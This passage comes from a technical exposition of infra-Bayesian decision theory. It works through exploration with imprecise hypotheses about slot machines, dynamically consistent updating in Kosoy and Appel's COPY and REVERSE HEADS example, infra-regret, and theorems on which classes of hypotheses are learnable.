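If the chance of a payout is sometimes above 0.7, the agent is even less likely to stop, so in any given round it is still playing the risky machine with probability at least 0.966. While it does, it earns on average at least 0.2 more per round than it would on the safe machine, so its expected gain is at least $0.966\times0.2\approx0.193$ per round.

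Now give G a weight of $w$ and I the rest. Over $N$ rounds, the policy beats always playing safe if

$$0.193\,w\,N>2(1-w).$$

This holds from 11 rounds on with $w=0.5$, and from about 1,025 rounds on with $w=0.01$. This policy may not be the best one. But every policy that never tries the risky machine earns exactly 0.5 a round, so once any policy earns more, the mixture agent's best policy must include trying the machine.

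The same reasoning works for an agent that discounts the future, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ replacing the number of rounds. This is 1,000 for $\gamma=0.999$. The discounted loss under I is still at most 2, because the agent is never more than 2 behind and later rounds count for less.

The limit of 4 is a compromise. With a lower limit, the agent risks less under I but is more likely to give up on a good machine under G. The last two columns of the table, calculated the same way, show how many rounds are enough for testing to beat playing safe.

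| Stop when failures lead by | Most it can lose under I | Chance of wrongly stopping under G, at most | Gain per round under G, at least | Rounds needed if G has weight 0.5 | Rounds needed if G has weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.114 | 5 | 434 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.163 | 7 | 607 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.034 | 0.193 | 11 | 1,025 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 21 | 1,983 |

An agent with few rounds to play does best with a low limit, and an agent with more rounds can use a higher one. With equal weights and 1,000 rounds, for example, the best limit is 7. As the horizon grows, the agent can raise its limit slowly enough that its loss per round under I shrinks towards zero, while its gain per round under G approaches the full 0.2.

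### Where the weights come from

Readers have asked Kosoy whether it is arbitrary for an agent to assign probabilities to hypotheses if it has no grounds for assigning them to the environments inside a hypothesis. Kosoy gave several answers.

One way to set the weights is to start with a prior that favours simple descriptions of the world, most of which are too complicated for the agent to compute with. The next step is to find, for each description, an imprecise hypothesis that the agent can handle and that is true if the description is. The hypothesis gets the description's weight. The agent then needs only to think it likely that one of its hypotheses is true, meaning that the hypothesis's set of environments contains the real one, even if it doesn't believe that any hypothesis describes the world completely.

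Another answer is that the weights set priorities. The designer wants the agent to do well under each hypothesis, but complicated hypotheses take longer to learn, so it is reasonable to demand less of the agent under those hypotheses by giving them less weight.

Kosoy also allows for an agent that has a whole set of priors and takes the worst case over those too. Suppose the agent knows only that G's weight is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.5. The policy with a limit of 4 does better the more weight G has, as long as there are at least 11 rounds, so the worst prior is the one with weight 0.01 and the agent needs about 1,025 rounds to justify testing. If it allowed every weight down to zero, it would be a plain maximin agent again and would never test. (A different approach drops the average and explores by taking the maximum across hypotheses.)

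None of these answers gives a single correct weight for G, but a patient agent doesn't need a precise figure. For any weight above zero, testing beats playing safe if the horizon is long enough, and the horizon required grows in proportion to the odds against G. An agent that gives G one chance in a thousand needs a horizon of a little over 10,000 rounds.

### Why the agent has to keep checking

Testing a machine for a while and then committing to the better one worked well for machines A and B, where the good machine never changed, but it fails here. Suppose the agent plays the risky machine 20 times, commits to it forever if it pays at least 12 times, and otherwise plays safe forever.

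Under hypothesis I, Murphy can let the machine pay 12 times during the test and never again. Over 1,000 rounds the agent then earns 12, while the safe machine would have paid 500. Under G, the policy's guaranteed gain over playing safe is at most 200. With equal weights, the policy's value is at least $0.5\times488-0.5\times200=144$ below that of always playing safe. A longer test would not help, since Murphy can wait for it to end. Over a long horizon, the policy can beat playing safe only if G has a weight above 5/7, the same weight a one-round agent would need to take the risk.

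*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that, because Murphy knows the agent's entire policy, Murphy may benefit from being generous for a while if this leads the agent to draw a false conclusion and later lose more than it gained.

If the agent stops once failures outnumber payouts by 4, Murphy gains nothing by letting the risky machine pay out first. Suppose the machine pays 100 times in a row and then never again. The agent plays through 104 failures before it stops, but it has also collected 100 payouts, so it ends up only 2 behind what the safe machine would have paid. It would be equally far behind if the risky machine had failed four times at the start.

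An agent with several uncertain machines can protect itself in a similar way. It mostly plays the machine with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. If Murphy makes a machine look good and then cuts its payouts, the machine's average falls and the agent switches to another.

Continual checking is worthwhile only if it would bring a gain under some hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent two arms whose chances of paying could change in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent had a single hypothesis that allowed everything within these ranges, and it always played the second arm, which guaranteed it 0.4 a round. Aryal and colleagues note that it would not switch even if the first arm kept paying more. They consider this correct, because an adversary could make the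 first arm look attractive and then cut its payouts once the agent chose it. A stopping rule would keep the loss from that trick small, but with only one hypothesis the agent has no expected gain to offset even a small loss. A second hypothesis, under which the first arm always pays with a chance of at least 0.6, would give a patient agent a reason to try it.

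## Updating without abandoning the plan to explore

The calculations above are for an agent that commits at the start to playing the risky machine until failures lead by 4. On AXRP, Kosoy said that an agent with convex sets of distributions can decide its entire policy in advance and never revise its beliefs. But a learning agent normally updates its beliefs after each observation and uses the new beliefs to choose its next action. Exploration then requires dynamic consistency, because a test gives up some reward now and can raise reward only through later choices. An agent that abandons the plan midway may lose that reward and gain little from the test.

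The obvious way to update a set of distributions, applying Bayes' rule to each one separately and keeping them all, makes the agent abandon the slot machine plan after one failed play. If the agent gives hypotheses I and G equal weight, its combined set consists of lotteries that each pair an environment from I with one from G and pick between them with equal chance. In one of these lotteries, the risky machine never pays in the environment from I, and its first play is certain to pay in the environment from G. (G requires only that the chance is never below 0.7.) Under that lottery, the first play can fail only if the environment from I was picked. After a failure, the updated set therefore includes an environment in which the machine never pays, and the agent plays safe for ever.

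In effect, the agent plays the risky machine only until the first failure. If the chance of a payout is 0.7 in every round, it plays 3.3 times on average. Each play earns an average of 0.2 more than the safe machine, so the total gain is about 0.67 however many rounds there are, whereas the original plan gained at least 0.193 per round. An agent that gave G a weight of 0.01 and foresaw its change of mind would never start, because the expected gain of $0.01\times0.67$ is smaller than the expected loss of $0.99\times0.5$.

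Successes also make this agent more pessimistic. After ten payouts in a row, its set includes a lottery between a machine that was certain to pay ten times and then never again, and one that pays with probability 0.7 each time. The ten payouts were about 35 times as likely with the first machine as with the second, so the odds in that lottery are now 35 to 1 that the machine will never pay again.

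Statisticians call separate updating the "generalized Bayes rule." *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that someone who starts with no information cannot learn anything by this rule, however strong the data.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Kosoy and Appel show the conflict in a smaller example. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the environment REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments and applies the maximin rule.

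When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two plans worth considering:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent plans to always say "tails", and the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so separate updating leaves the agent just as unsure which one it is in. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0 either way. The agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan, and if it says "heads", it has in effect followed the worse plan.

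A reader of the original post suggested a change that removes this indifference. In the changed version, saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of nothing. The plan of matching the coin then has a worst case of 0.3, still below 0.5. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing, so the agent strictly prefers to break its plan.

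Kosoy and Appel allow only deterministic policies, but randomising would not remove the conflict. In the original version, the best randomised plan is to say "tails" after heads with probability 3/4, which guarantees 0.625. After separate updating, the agent prefers to toss a fair coin, which lowers the whole policy's guarantee to 0.5.

The original plan was to hedge by saying "tails" after heads. This earns nothing in COPY, but there the agent could count on earning 1 if the coin landed tails. REVERSE HEADS offered only 0.5 in that case, so it was the environment where the agent most needed to do well after heads. Separate updating discards the tails branch, and this information with it.

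Economists have proposed other rules, some of which discard some of the distributions. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes a range of rules. Separate updating, at one end, keeps every distribution, while maximum likelihood updating, at the other, keeps only those that made the observation most probable. Kovach's own rule keeps those that made it probable enough. None of these rules would help here, because COPY and REVERSE HEADS made heads equally probable.

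### Remembering what did not happen

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to store more information about each distribution. After an observation, they replace the distribution with a pair $(m,b)$.

The first part, $m$, is what remains of the distribution after the agent deletes every history that the observation has ruled out. The agent does not scale up the rest, so the total of $m$ is the probability that the distribution gave to the observation. (A distribution whose total need not be 1 is a *measure*.) The second part, $b$, is a constant that records how much expected utility the deleted histories contributed under the agent's plan. If the agent is considering a continuation that gives utility $f$ on the remaining histories, the pair gives it the value

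$$m(f)+b ,$$

where $m(f)$ is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its share of $m$. The agent chooses the continuation with the highest worst-case value over all its pairs.

After the coin lands heads, $m$ has a total of 0.5 for both environments. In COPY, the agent would have earned 1 if the coin had landed tails, so $b=0.5\times1=0.5$. In REVERSE HEADS it would have earned 0.5, so $b=0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The two answers now have these values:

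| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | $0.5\times0+0.5=0.5$ | $0.5\times1+0.25=0.75$ | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | $0.5\times1+0.5=1$ | $0.5\times0+0.25=0.25$ | 0.25 |

These numbers are the same as at the start, so the agent says "tails" as planned. In the reader's version, "heads" is worth $0.5\times0.1+0.25=0.3$ in REVERSE HEADS, and the agent still says "tails".

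The agent needs both parts of the pair, the unscaled measure and the constant. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. An agent that scaled both back up to 1 would forget that the first had made the observation fifty times as likely. If it instead kept the measures unscaled but left out the constants, the worst case would almost always come from the distribution that had made the observation less likely, because utilities multiplied by 0.01 are nearly always smaller.

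The constants correct this if the plan would have done reasonably well on the deleted histories. Suppose it would have earned 0.6 there under either distribution. The constants are then $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ and $0.99\times0.6=0.594$. A continuation that earns 0.4 under both distributions is worth 0.5 by the first pair and 0.598 by the second. The first pair now determines the worst case, so the agent takes into account the distribution under which the observation was likely.

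Kosoy and Appel proved that this update is dynamically consistent. If its behaviour on all other histories stays fixed, the agent ranks continuations after the observation the same way it would have ranked the corresponding complete policies at the start. Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions.

Epstein and Schneider showed that if an agent's preferences come from a set of ordinary probability distributions at every stage, the agent can be dynamically consistent only when the set is rectangular, which can remove the reason to explore. Kosoy and Appel drop the requirement that preferences take this form at every stage, so their agent can start with a set that isn't rectangular, such as the one for machines A and B, and still stick to its plan. The tradeoff is that its current choice may depend on what it would have earned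 in situations that can no longer arise.

The exact update also requires the agent to know what it would have done on every other history, since it cannot calculate the constants otherwise. Kosoy and Appel treat exact updating as a theoretical ideal that real agents will not meet.

### Bayes' theorem for imprecise hypotheses

An agent with an infra-Bayesian mixture must also update the weights of its hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent multiplies each weight by the hypothesis's *likelihood*, the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observation, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An imprecise hypothesis, such as total ignorance, may not assign a single probability to the observation.

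Kosoy and Appel found a quantity that can take the likelihood's place. Let $o$ be the history the agent has observed. For each environment $\mu$ in hypothesis $h_i$, let $\mu(o)$ be the probability of $o$ under the agent's policy, and let $b_\mu$ be the expected utility that the plan gets from all other histories. If the agent's utility were certain to be $x$ after $o$, the worst-case value under the hypothesis would be

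$$W_i(x)=\min_{\mu\in h_i}\big(\mu(o)\,x+b_\mu\big).$$

The substitute for the likelihood is the difference between the best and the worst that could follow:

$$L_i=W_i(1)-W_i(0).$$

The new weights are then

$$w_i'=\frac{w_iL_i}{\sum_j w_jL_j}.$$

If a hypothesis contains only one environment, $b_\mu$ cancels out and $L_i$ is $\mu(o)$, so the formula becomes Bayes' theorem. The agent also updates each hypothesis using the pairs described above, and rescales its values so that the worst continuation scores 0 and the best scores 1. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating the hypotheses separately and reweighting them in this way gives the same result as updating the whole mixture at once.

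For example, suppose the agent has two equally weighted hypotheses about the risky machine. Under the first, the chance of a payout is exactly 0.8, and the second is total ignorance. The agent plays once, and its plan would have earned 0.5 if the result had been different.

Say the machine pays. For the precise hypothesis, $L=0.8$. Under total ignorance, the chance of the payout was some unknown $p$, so the constant is $0.5(1-p)$ and

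$$W(1)=\min_p\,\big(p+0.5(1-p)\big)=0.5,\qquad W(0)=\min_p\,0.5(1-p)=0 .$$

The first minimum is at $p=0$ and the second at $p=1$, and the difference gives $L=0.5$. If the machine fails instead, the same calculation gives 0.5 for total ignorance and 0.2 for the precise hypothesis.

| Result of the play | $L$ for the precise hypothesis | $L$ for total ignorance | New weight of total ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
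| Success | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

A success shifts weight towards the precise hypothesis and a failure shifts it towards ignorance, as one might expect.

### What the weights mean

In this example, total ignorance gets the same likelihoods as a fair coin, but only because the alternative result was worth 0.5. If it had been worth 0.9, $L$ for total ignorance would have been 0.9 after either result. The weight of total ignorance would then have risen from 0.5 to 0.53 after a success and to 0.82 after a failure. The two values of $L$ add up to 1.8, so they can't be the probabilities of the two results. Kosoy and Appel warn that $L$ is better thought of as a scaling factor.

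$L$ measures how much the worst case under a hypothesis depends on what happens after the observation. Under total ignorance, Murphy could have chosen the other result. If that result was worth 0.5, the overall worst case can't be higher than 0.5, however well things go after the observed one. If it was worth 0, the worst case is 0 whatever the agent does next, so $L=0$ and total ignorance drops out of the mixture, like the meteor hypothesis. Total ignorance can therefore drop out even though it allows every possible history, whereas a precise hypothesis drops out only if it gave the observation zero probability.

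Kosoy says that, because of its prior, an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't start out completely uncertain and then gradually become less so as it gets evidence. Its Knightian uncertainty may grow or shrink when it updates. Kosoy was replying to a critic who assumed that the agent would treat everything it didn't understand as a hostile superintelligence until proven otherwise.

The weight on total ignorance can grow even when the evidence looks favourable. Suppose the machine pays ten times in a row, and every other history would still have been worth 0.5. Under the precise hypothesis, the ten payouts had probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. For total ignorance, $L$ is still 0.5, since Murphy could have made the ten payouts certain or impossible. Total ignorance now has a weight of about 0.82.

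This is not alarming, because updating also changes how the agent evaluates its options under total ignorance. The weight alone therefore doesn't measure how strongly the agent believes that nothing can be known about the machine. Under total ignorance, any continuation that guarantees a total utility of at least 0.5, including what the agent has already won, gets the full score of 1, because guaranteeing more would not improve the overall worst case. The agent can therefore risk some of its winnings without lowering this score.

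The same effect keeps the agent to its plan for the machines that hypotheses I and G describe. Under I, the plan can end up 2 behind the safe machine, whether the first play succeeds or fails. If the first play fails, the agent is 0.5 behind, and quitting would prevent any further loss on this branch. But the worst case under I would still be a loss of 2, because Murphy could have let the first play succeed and caused the full loss later. Quitting therefore doesn't improve the worst case under I, and under G it means giving up a good machine, so the agent keeps playing.

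Once the agent is 2 behind, another failure would lower the worst case under I. The agent then weighs that loss against the possible gain under G, as it did when it chose its limit, and reaches the same answer.

### Whether earlier preferences should bind the agent

The reader who proposed the reward of 0.1 did not see why the agent should stick to a plan it made when the coin could still have landed tails. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can secure 0.1 by saying "heads", but the plan requires it to give this up.

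Another reader told the story in a different order. Someone who hasn't heard of any coin must choose between "heads" and "tails", and is indifferent. A voice then explains that a coin was tossed and came up heads, and what each answer would have earned if it had come up tails. The rewards now on offer have not changed, but the person is supposed to stop being indifferent and say "tails".

Appel compared this to counterfactual mugging, a problem Kosoy also used on AXRP to show what is wrong with separate updating. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays a million dollars, but only to someone who would have paid after heads. Someone who would pay gains 499,950 dollars on average, although anyone who has already seen heads only loses by paying. Appel would pay, and sees the story with the voice as the same problem,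 except that one learns about it late. The comparison won't persuade anyone who would refuse to pay Omega.

Kosoy's answer relies less on intuitions about Omega. The same complaint applies to ordinary Bayesianism, since priors are subjective and one can ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. Some people think they needn't, but it is still worth asking what an agent would do if its earlier self could enforce its wishes, especially when designing a learning algorithm. Regret bounds, which limit how much an agent can lose while it learns, measure its behaviour from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm meant to satisfy them should stay consistent with that standpoint.

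This reply seems right for exploration. The designer of the slot machine agent wants it to do well over the whole run if G is true, and an agent that quits at the first failure doesn't, even if quitting looks reasonable to it at the time. The reply gives less reason to follow the plan in a single round of COPY or REVERSE HEADS, where the agent can't learn anything to use later.

Kosoy allows one kind of exception, when an earlier self has reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance because the later self has had time to run calculations that the earlier one had not. The agent's beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways that the usual update rule doesn't permit. If the agent treats the results of the calculations as observations too, the usual rule applies again.

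A third reader doubted that full consistency was worth the effort, since people and other agents with limited resources don't achieve it. The reader asked for a weaker condition that would only limit the utility an agent loses through inconsistency. Kosoy saw no need to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but expected that practical algorithms might use simplified updates. Appel said they were both looking for a weaker condition and would be extremely interested to find one.

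## What has been proved about learning

Consistent updating makes the agent carry out its plan, but doesn't ensure that the plan is good. For hypotheses G and I, a direct calculation showed that the best plan includes trying the risky machine. A theorem of Kosoy and Appel extends this result to every countable collection of hypotheses that some agent could learn. The theorem requires a definition of regret suited to hypotheses that leave part of the environment's behavior unspecified.

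### Infra-regret

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, which is too demanding a standard when the world is unpredictable. Suppose a fair coin toss for each round has fixed the risky machine's payouts in advance. The best policy for that exact sequence plays the risky machine whenever it is about to pay and the safe machine otherwise, earning about 0.75 a round. An agent that can't see the sequence averages 0.5 whatever it does. Its regret per round stays near 0.25 however long it plays, even though it makes no mistakes.

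*Infra-regret* compares the agent with what the hypothesis allows anyone to guarantee. For a hypothesis $h$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$R_h(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_h(\pi')-V_h(\pi),$$

where $V_h$ is the worst-case value under $h$. Under hypothesis I, nobody can guarantee more than 0.5 a round, so always playing safe has an infra-regret of zero. Under G, always playing the risky machine guarantees 0.7, so always playing safe has an infra-regret of 0.2. If a hypothesis contains a single environment, infra-regret is ordinary regret.

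With prior weights $w_i$, the average infra-regret of a policy is

$$\bar R(\pi)=\sum_i w_i R_{h_i}(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\max_{\pi'}V_{h_i}(\pi')\;-\;V(\pi).$$

Kosoy interprets the first sum as the performance of an agent that knows which hypothesis is true. This sum doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest mixture value $V$ also has the lowest average infra-regret. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many actions and observations. Regrouping the prior into different hypotheses with the same combined set can change the first sum, and therefore the regret an observer attributes to the agent, but it doesn't change $V$ or the agent's behaviour.

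### The optimal policy learns whatever is learnable

A class of hypotheses $h_1,h_2,\dots$ is *learnable* if there is a family of policies $\sigma_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that for every $i$

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}R_{h_i}(\sigma_\gamma)=0 .$$

The same policy has to do well under every hypothesis, since the agent doesn't know at the start which one is true. The class consisting of G and I is learnable. If the agent plays the risky machine until failures outnumber successes by some limit, its infra-regret is small under both hypotheses, and raising the limit slowly as $\gamma$ approaches 1 makes both regrets approach zero. Hutter's two environments with heaven and hell behind opposite doors are not learnable, because an agent that picks the wrong door can't leave hell.

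The theorem concerns a learnable class with countably many hypotheses, each with positive prior weight. For each $\gamma$, let $\pi^*_\gamma$ be a policy that maximises the mixture value $V$. These policies learn the class, which means that their infra-regret under every hypothesis goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short three-step proof.

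The first step shows that the average infra-regret of the learning policies $\sigma_\gamma$ goes to zero. Choose any small $\varepsilon>0$. The weights add up to 1, so there is a number $N$ such that all the hypotheses after the first $N$ have a total weight below $\varepsilon/2$. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so infra-regret is never above 1, and these later hypotheses contribute less than $\varepsilon/2$ to the average. Each of the first $N$ hypotheses has a threshold for $\gamma$ beyond which the infra-regret of $\sigma_\gamma$ stays below $\varepsilon/2$. Beyond the largest of these $N$ thresholds, the first $N$ hypotheses also contribute less than $\varepsilon/2$, so

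$$\bar R(\sigma_\gamma)<\varepsilon .$$

Next, $\pi^*_\gamma$ has the lowest average infra-regret of all policies, which means that

$$\bar R(\pi^*_\gamma)\le\bar R(\sigma_\gamma)<\varepsilon .$$

Finally, infra-regret is never negative, so no single term of the average can be larger than the whole. For every $i$,

$$w_iR_{h_i}(\pi^*_\gamma)\le\bar R(\pi^*_\gamma)<\varepsilon,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad R_{h_i}(\pi^*_\gamma)<\frac{\varepsilon}{w_i}.$$

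The weight $w_i$ is fixed and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, which completes the proof.

The second step forces the agent to explore, even though the definition of $V$ doesn't reward curiosity or information. The optimal policy can't have a higher average infra-regret than a policy that learns, and a policy that never explores has a higher one. With equal weights on G and I, always playing safe has an average infra-regret of 0.1 at every horizon. When $\gamma=0.999$, the plan with a limit of 4 has an infra-regret of at most about 0.002 under I and 0.007 under G, for an average below 0.005. The optimal policy must do at least as well, so it must try the risky machine.

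The theorem also covers the plain maximin agent, whose class contains one hypothesis. If that hypothesis is I, always playing safe has no infra-regret, so the agent counts as learning its class even though it never explores. The theorem implies exploration only when the class contains a hypothesis under which exploring raises the guarantee.

### What the agent is guaranteed

Suppose the true environment $\mu$ lies in the hypothesis $h$. Since $V_h(\pi)$ is the lowest expected utility that any environment in $h$ gives the policy,

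$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]\;\ge\;V_h(\pi)\;=\;\max_{\pi'}V_h(\pi')-R_h(\pi).$$

As the infra-regret goes to zero, the agent's expected utility is at least the maximin value of $h$, minus an error that also goes to zero. The limit is taken over agents with longer and longer horizons. The result applies to a patient agent's discounted utility over its whole life, and it doesn't bound the time an agent with a particular $\gamma$ needs to finish learning.

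Several hypotheses can be true at once, because their sets overlap. If the risky machine pays with probability 0.9 in every round, hypotheses G and I are both true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns at least about as much as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. In this example, that hypothesis is G, which guarantees 0.7 a round.

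The agent is not guaranteed the remaining 0.2, though it may well collect it, since a policy that settles on the risky machine earns whatever the machine pays. But in a more complicated world, exploiting the true environment might take a different policy from the one that is best under G, and an agent can have low infra-regret without finding that policy. A guarantee of 0.9 would require the prior to give weight to another hypothesis, under which the chance never falls below 0.9. The theorem gives no guarantee if none of the hypotheses is true.

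Game theorists work with the same kind of guarantee. Their usual model is a *stochastic game*, in which two players' actions together determine the rewards and the next state. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the *value* of the game is what a player can secure against any opponent. In *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023) measure a learner's regret against this value. They observe that the learner has to find a defensive strategy that works but doesn't have to exploit a weak opponent.

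A natural stronger requirement is that the learner do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what the opponent actually did. Cravic and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can achieve this in general, even in games of fixed length. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which the unavoidable regret by this standard grows exponentially with the length of the game, and they give this as their reason for using the maximin value.

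Redescribing the game can sometimes strengthen the guarantee. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) considers a learner whose opponent happens to use one fixed strategy. The learner then faces an ordinary environment, which can be treated as a different game where the opponent has only one action in each state. The value of that game is the most the learner could earn against the fixed strategy, so bounding regret against this value also bounds regret against the best response. The paper describes this reasoning as cumbersome, notes that it fails as soon as the opponent deviates slightly, and proposes a more flexible measure of regret. Alternatively, a prior over imprecise hypotheses can include the fixed strategy, total freedom for the opponent, and intermediate hypotheses that allow small deviations. The agent then gets the best guarantee that any true hypothesis in the prior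 provides.

### The cost of a small prior weight

The last step of the proof divides the average infra-regret by the weight of the hypothesis. For a hypothesis with weight $2^{-20}$, the resulting bound on infra-regret is about a million times the average. An average of 0.001 therefore guarantees nothing about this hypothesis. Guaranteeing an infra-regret below 0.01 under it requires an average below about $10^{-8}$.

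If G had this weight, the plan with a limit of 4 would be sure to beat always playing safe only if the horizon were at least about 11 million rounds. The agent would need a longer horizon than before, but no more test plays.

In some problems no agent can avoid a delay of this size. For example, a lock might have two buttons and a code of 20 presses that makes a machine give a reward of at least 0.7 a round from then on. Each of the $2^{20}$ possible codes is a hypothesis, and all have equal weight. Each press takes a round in which the agent could have received 0.5 elsewhere. A round can complete at most one code, so an agent with 1,000 rounds leaves more than 99.9 percent of the codes untried, however it searches. The factor in the theorem is a worst-case bound, though, and learning can be much quicker when one test gives evidence about many hypotheses.

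### Which classes are learnable

The theorem is useful only if interesting classes are learnable. A countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. To see why, suppose that for each $n$ we have a family of policies that learns the first $n$ hypotheses. As $\gamma$ rises, we switch to the $n$th family once its infra-regret under each of those hypotheses is below $1/n$ for all higher $\gamma$, and later to the family for $n+1$ by the same rule. Every hypothesis is eventually among the first $n$, and its infra-regret then tends to zero.

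Classes of bandits with a credal set for each arm are always learnable. In every round, Murphy picks a new distribution from the chosen arm's credal set and may use the whole history to do so. The guaranteed mean of an arm is the lowest average payout that its credal set allows. Let M be the arm with the highest guaranteed mean, and let $v$ be that mean. The best worst-case value is $v$ a round, which an agent that knew which arm was M would get by always playing it.

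The learning policy never stops testing all the arms in turn, but it does so at growing intervals. In all other rounds, it plays the arm with the best average so far. For example, it might test in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives 100 tests in the first 10,000 rounds (1 percent) and 1,000 in the first million (0.1 percent).

The tests never stop, so the number of times the agent plays M grows without limit. Each play pays at least $v$ on average, whatever happened before, so by the law of large numbers M's running average eventually falls at most slightly below $v$. For any arm, consider the most recent round in which the agent played it for its good average rather than as a test. Just before that round, the arm's average was at least as high as M's, so the agent had earned about $v$ or more per play of that arm on average. Any later plays were tests, which make up a vanishing share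 of all rounds. Across all arms, the agent therefore earns an average of at least $v$ per round, minus an error that shrinks to zero. The same holds for the discounted utility, because for $\gamma$ near 1 nearly all the weight falls on stretches long enough for the averages to settle.

Murphy knows the policy and can try to exploit it by making a bad arm look good. Suppose M yields an average reward of 0.7, and another arm gives a reward of 1 on 70 plays in a row and then nothing. The other arm's average stays at or above 0.7 for 30 failures, after which the agent leaves. The agent has then earned 70 over 100 plays, the same as M would have given on average. Murphy can keep the agent on another arm only if that arm yields at least as much as M on average, so the agent does no worse by staying. Murphy also can't keep M's average low for long, because the credal set contains no environment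 where that happens.

This policy does not use the hypotheses, so the same policy learns every class of such bandits. The theorem then implies that an agent that maximises the value of a mixture over countably many such bandits learns them too, if every weight is positive.

Kosoy gives another simple construction for worlds that come in *episodes*, where nothing carries over from one episode to the next. It treats each of finitely many hypotheses as an arm of a bandit, and pulling an arm means following that hypothesis's best policy for one episode. Some bandit algorithms do nearly as well as the best single arm even if an adversary sets the rewards. If some hypothesis is true, its arm yields at least that hypothesis's maximin value per episode, so the algorithm gets nearly that much or more.

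Most real situations don't reset, and actions change the state of the world. The broadest class that *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* discusses is finite decision processes with credal transitions. The world is in one of finitely many states, though the agent may not be able to see which. After each action, Murphy picks a distribution for the next state from a credal set that depends on the current state and the action. Appel and Kosoy's example of a robot among people fits this description. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but people may react to the robot in ways that only a set of distributions can cover.

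Such a process is *communicating* if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that is certain to take it from one to the other eventually, whatever Murphy does within the hypothesis. A theorem credited to Kosoy shows that classes of finite communicating processes are learnable. The condition ensures that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) explains why some such condition is necessary. If an opponent can lock the learner into a bad state, the learner may enter that state before it has learned to avoid it, and its regret then grows forever. Kosoy mentions that weaker conditions also suffice, for example that the agent can always force a return to the starting state.

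Nobody seems to have published a full proof of the communicating theorem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states it without one. The closest published results are about stochastic games, with Murphy as the opponent:

| Result | One unbroken life | Works without seeing the opponent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | yes | no |
| Cravic and colleagues | yes | no |
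| *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* | no, episodes | yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | no, episodes | yes |

Wei and colleagues need a weaker condition than Kosoy's. For each strategy of the opponent, the learner must have some way to reach any state within a bounded expected time, but that way may depend on the strategy. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) improves their regret bound under the same condition. However, Wei and colleagues assume that the learner sees the opponent's actions, and their bound grows with the number of actions the opponent has. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't see which distribution Murphy picked, and a credal set can contain infinitely many distributions.

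*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) removes both limitations for games played in episodes. The learner doesn't observe the opponent's actions, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of those actions. Appel and Kosoy also prove a result for episodes, in which the agent chooses a policy for each episode and then observes the whole episode. These proofs make the theorem plausible, but none of them covers hidden states, an unseen opponent and a lack of resets together. The only support for the full version is Kosoy's claim.

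According to Kosoy, classes like these are also learnable for an agent that, instead of using the maximin rule, values a policy by a fixed weighted average of its worst and best cases. Such an agent is less pessimistic within each hypothesis. But a rule that adds the worst case for one kind of reward to the worst case for another can make learning impossible. Kosoy has asked, as an open problem, which other rules allow learning.

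### Why have a prior over hypotheses but not inside them?

Average infra-regret again raises the question of why an agent should assign probabilities to hypotheses when it assigns none to the environments inside each hypothesis. A reader of Gelb's exposition found the definition strangely layered for this reason.

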